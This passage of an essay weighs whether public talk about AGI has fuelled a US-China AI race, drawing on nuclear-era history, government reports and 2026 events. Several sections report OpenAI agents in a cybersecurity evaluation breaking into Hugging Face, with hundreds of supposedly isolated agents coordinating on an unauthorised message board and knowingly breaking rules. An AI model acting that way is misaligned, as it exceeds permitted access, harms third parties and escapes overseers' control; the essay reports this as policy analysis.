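Choosing a frame amounts to concealment if it misleads listeners about the speaker's views. Someone who expects AGI soon can spend a whole speech on the danger of losing control of it without misleading anyone. But they would be concealing their view if they let the audience think AGI is decades away or dodged a direct question about it.

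Karnofsky showed that writers can be open about how they frame a subject. In a footnote to his essay on spreading messages, he said he had called his earlier series "the most important century" partly because a period of time would be less exciting to the people he was most worried about. He had also raised the problem of misaligned AI before discussing how soon advanced AI might arrive, and had accepted podcast invitations without seeking them. He could tell readers about these choices without undermining them. If a strategy would fail once the audience learned of it, the speaker is probably doing more than framing.

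### Did the warnings advertise the technology?

Marcus has a different complaint about people who warn that AGI is near. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued in early 2026 that they had wanted to slow AI down but had sped it up instead. He said they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity", which was more useful because they seemed independent, and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

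Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Hegseth rebuffed him and made a deal with OpenAI. Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks doomers expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments and never considered what impulsive or ideological officials would do with a technology described as the hinge of history.

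Marcus's argument is a fair warning to anyone who plans to persuade governments, but it is a much weaker explanation of Hegseth's behaviour. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" responsible. He gives no evidence that Hegseth had listened to doomers, or that they influenced him more than the companies' sales pitches or the models themselves did.

The charge also assumes that the warnings were overblown. Marcus supports this with a list of language models' failings he drew up in the summer of 2025. They miscounted letters, made illegal chess moves and invented facts. He could hardly name a domain in which they acted autonomously, and he saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work.

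Events in 2026 made the last two points out of date. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge guided the approach and found the proof with Claude.

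Marcus makes a better argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. They accuse people who say AGI is already here of confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. A proof and a break-in do not establish that kind of flexibility. But most of the people Marcus blames were warning that AI would soon be very powerful, and by late 2026 "overblown" is a poor description of those warnings.

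Warnings about AGI may have done harm even if they were accurate, because accurate claims can make officials want a technology just as exaggerated ones can. But if AI really is as powerful as doomers claim, governments would probably have noticed before long anyway.

### When anyone can see what AI can do

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner could tell most of his readers something new. By late 2026 officials could try the models themselves, and a break-in by AI agents or the solution of a famous mathematical problem made the news whether or not advocates of a slowdown mentioned it. An advocate who avoids saying that AI is powerful is now hiding very little, so this restraint matters less than it did in 2024.

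Some of the beliefs that drive a race still depend on persuasion. Leaders have to rely on someone's forecast or interpretation to judge whether superintelligence would let one country disarm another's nuclear submarines, or whether China is trying to build it first. A mathematical proof can't settle either question, so a confident essay can still influence leaders.

Speakers still choose how to frame an incident. One official may see the attack on Hugging Face as a preview of a cyberweapon that their country must have before its rivals, while another may see that a leading developer could not control its own agents and question the rush to build more capable ones. Rendall and colleagues cite the attack as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. In September 2026, amid public warnings of catastrophe and calls for a slowdown, President Trump framed AI as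 a competition, insisting that America was leading China and everyone else.

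## Evidence on whether talk has driven the race

Showing that talk about AGI drove a decision requires evidence that the decision-makers relied on that talk and would otherwise have chosen differently. There is some evidence of this kind for the atomic bomb and much less for AGI.

### Two crash programmes against rivals that were not racing

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two American crash programmes that began with a mistake about the enemy. Belfield wrote it for AI researchers who might one day feel they had to join a sprint to AGI. He relied mainly on a history by Richard Rhodes and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation.

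In August 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme, because they feared a German one. Roosevelt approved serious work in October 1941. In June 1942, Germany decided against a crash programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The Americans carried on. Joseph Rotblat, who learned in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, was the only scientist to resign over it. Belfield thinks the American sprint may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

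The second mistake was the "missile gap". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November, the Gaither Report warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such missiles by 1961, and thousands later in the decade. In 1961, American intelligence counted four Soviet missiles, while the United States had about forty. Belfield thinks fear of the gap brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years.

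The atomic bomb is the better evidence that persuasion can start a sprint. According to Belfield, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all judged that a bomb would cost too much and probably come too late for the war. The United States did little for two years after Einstein's letter, until a visiting Australian scientist won over American colleagues and promised that Britain would share its research. Scientists' advocacy plausibly explains why only the United States went ahead, though it also had far more money and industry to spare.

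Little of this persuasion was public. Einstein and Szilárd wrote a private letter, and Ellsberg learned about the missile gap from highly classified estimates. Public talk played some part, since John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". But secrecy made the mistake harder to correct, because the government classified the 1961 count above Top Secret. Avoiding public hype would not have changed the secret forecasts. On this evidence, what experts tell officials in private may matter more than what they publish.

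Readers on the EA Forum objected that Belfield had the benefit of hindsight. One argued that the scientists, facing a possible Nazi bomb, were right to race given what they knew. Belfield agreed that both sprints were defensible when they began, but found it striking that the build-up continued after better information arrived. Another reader pointed out that he had only briefly mentioned the opposite mistake, underestimating a rival. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build its own bomb, for example, and it took four years. Belfield replied that he wanted people to check whether they were in a race, and had not tried to show that governments usually overestimate their rivals.

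Two cases involving biological weapons are more relevant to what speakers should say. A commenter wrote that Japan supposedly started its programme because it took Western warnings about germ warfare and calls for a ban as a sign that Western countries had such weapons. If that is right, it is a historical example of the well-meant warning that Karnofsky feared. The Soviet case shows that reassurance can fail. Richard Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat and went on to build the largest bioweapons programme in history.

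### From the essay to Washington

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024. The report's first recommendation was a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multi-year government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give their supplies national priority. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

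One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely (2024) searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommended racing to build it. It also contained basic mistakes, such as several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Lovely didn't rule out that China was racing, but he thought the commission would have published solid evidence if it had any.

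Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave a reason that did not depend on such evidence. He told Axios (2025) that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. A lack of evidence will not reassure someone who reasons this way. Belfield had advised almost the opposite, to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before joining a sprint. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. This is the competition frame, but nothing in the published interview indicates where he picked it up.

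Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that policymakers and national security officials passed Aschenbrenner's essay around and that Ivanka Trump praised it online. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, sensed when he read it that someone in national security would decide it required action. But Goldman traces no particular policy to the essay. An AI governance expert told her that Aschenbrenner had mostly packaged what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories.

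Much of the American talk about a race is older than the essay. In 2022 Belfield was already worried by Senator Tom Cotton's remarks about an AI arms race, and that October the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond had already used the Manhattan Project comparison in Politico, though he was calling for a project on AI safety. When the commission published its recommendation, one EA Forum reader wrote in distress that "we contributed to this", since many important people had read Aschenbrenner. Another blamed the chip controls, which many people in AI policy had supported, and thought no policy could be worse for preventing an arms race.

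The essay may well have helped turn a general wish to stay ahead of China into a specific proposal about AGI. The timing and wording fit, but they show only that the essay came before the proposal. Better evidence might come from the commission's drafts and correspondence, or from an experiment that gave officials the forecast either with or without its references to China.

### What the Trump administration took up

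The Trump administration adopted the Manhattan Project comparison but used it more loosely. On 28 February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which dates from the wartime project, and called for a "Manhattan Project 2" in AI. A photograph published by the laboratory shows Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, beside him at the news conference. In July, Wright wrote on X that the AI race was "the second Manhattan project", The Hill reported in *Trump Energy secretary*.

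The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, also from July 2025, describes the country as being in a race for "global dominance". As quoted in The Hill, it says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and it compares this to the space race. The race it describes is over industry and influence as well as weapons, and doesn't depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticised the plan for leaving out AGI and superintelligence, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) similarly complained that it didn't engage with how to govern them.

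President Trump came closest to the commission's proposal on 24 November 2025, when he ordered the creation of the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) begins with a race for global technology dominance and describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission is about using AI in science. The Energy Department will combine government data, supercomputers and AI agents to work on at least twenty problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity of American research. The order does not mention AGI or set a budget, and it tells officials to look for opportunities to collaborate with other countries.

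In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a House committee that more than fifteen agencies had committed over 5 billion dollars to AI-driven research, according to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). Belfield's benchmark for a sprint, 0.4% of GDP, was about 84 billion dollars a year when he wrote. Even if the agencies spent 5 billion dollars in a single year, that would be about 6% of his figure. Five billion dollars is also about a tenth of the investment Alibaba had announced.

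The administration has also done things that make little sense in a race for a decisive weapon. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Race language spread through the government in 2025, but a crash programme for AGI did not follow. Officials may invoke the Manhattan Project only because it is a familiar way to say that something is urgent.

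Even without a crash programme, race talk can obstruct a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration and other critics of AI regulation cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. That argument requires no government spending and can be used against even modest safety rules. It is hard to tell how much difference it makes, because the same administration also favours deregulation in industries where nobody talks about superintelligence.

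### What China has been doing

If American talk is creating a race, the effect should eventually show in the Chinese government's behavior. Lovely found ordinary industrial ambitions in China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which Americans often cite. The plan's target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which he put at about 190 billion dollars. A commercial forecast for 2030 put the Chinese market at 155 billion dollars and the American one at 224 billion, so China could meet its target and still be behind. The plan also calls for AI laws and ethical norms, though Lovely warned against taking such promises at face value, since governments have reasons to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate.

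Lovely added to his article a comment in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern relayed a report by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. Gwern was struck that Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, because Hsu had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West. According to Hsu, nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic support from top leaders, who were more concerned about chips, Taiwan and demographics. People expected to let the Americans find out what worked, then copy it and sell it more cheaply.

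This is a second-hand summary of one visitor's conversations, and it predates DeepSeek's success in January 2025. It also does not rule out a later race. Gwern imagined Xi Jinping declaring a national emergency as soon as the United States demonstrated an AGI, and asked what the Americans would do with a lead of a year or two.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric with Cave in 2018, returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these actors believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to how groups with inside information and an interest in competition have exaggerated foreign dangers in the past.

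Their own doubts about whether China is racing, published in October 2026, rest partly on what China says and does in public. They also saw less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. But public behaviour is an imperfect guide. Outsiders did not know about Germany's decision in 1942 or the four Soviet missiles, and a secret Chinese programme could be just as hard to see.

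China's visible policy emphasizes goals other than winning a race. Just Security describes a shift towards an "adoption-first strategy" of spreading AI widely through the domestic economy. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 asks governments and companies to cooperate and to build digital infrastructure faster, and does not call for a race.

EA Forum readers argued over the same question in March 2026, when one of them posted a Claude-compiled review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts. One reader saw no sign of the arms race central to the essay. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, which somewhat supported Aschenbrenner, but found little evidence of a state push. Chinese investment in AI was tiny compared with America's, and Beijing was discouraging or delaying imports of the H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell, because it wanted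 to build up Huawei. A government that believed AGI was near and decisive would probably not turn those chips away. The reviewer added that spying on American laboratories might have happened without becoming known.

The main evidence that talk has driven the race is that people in China have begun to talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's roadmap is the best-known example, and Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report on how such talk was attracting attention in the United States. The Chinese talk followed the commission's report and Wright's speeches, but also DeepSeek's success, three years of chip controls and similar announcements by American companies. Any of these could explain it, and the government may not share a chief executive's ambitions.

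So far, American officials have announced a second Manhattan Project several times without any visible Chinese sprint in reply. This counts against the idea that such talk quickly sets off a race, though Beijing might respond differently to an actual American programme on that scale. It also casts some doubt on Aschenbrenner's expectation that impressive AI would prompt China to act whatever anyone wrote. By October 2026 AI had become very impressive, but Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing.

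### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported a surge of public attention to the risk. Coxon's warning was close to the loud warning that MIRI had wanted.

President Trump's answer was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote from a New York Times article of 14 September. Congress also did little. The same newspaper had reported in a headline the day before that, as fears of catastrophe grew, "Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers".

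MIRI's prominent warning of extinction did not cause Trump's attitude, because his administration had been talking about winning an AI race since early 2025. But the warning also did not change how he framed the issue. MIRI could reply that it hoped to influence politicians through their voters, which takes longer than a few weeks.

Some technology leaders responded by proposing restraint. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

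The September warnings may have contributed to this proposal, but OpenAI also had to account for its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The two men were asking for an agreement between laboratories, which doesn't show whether the US and Chinese governments would accept limits as well.
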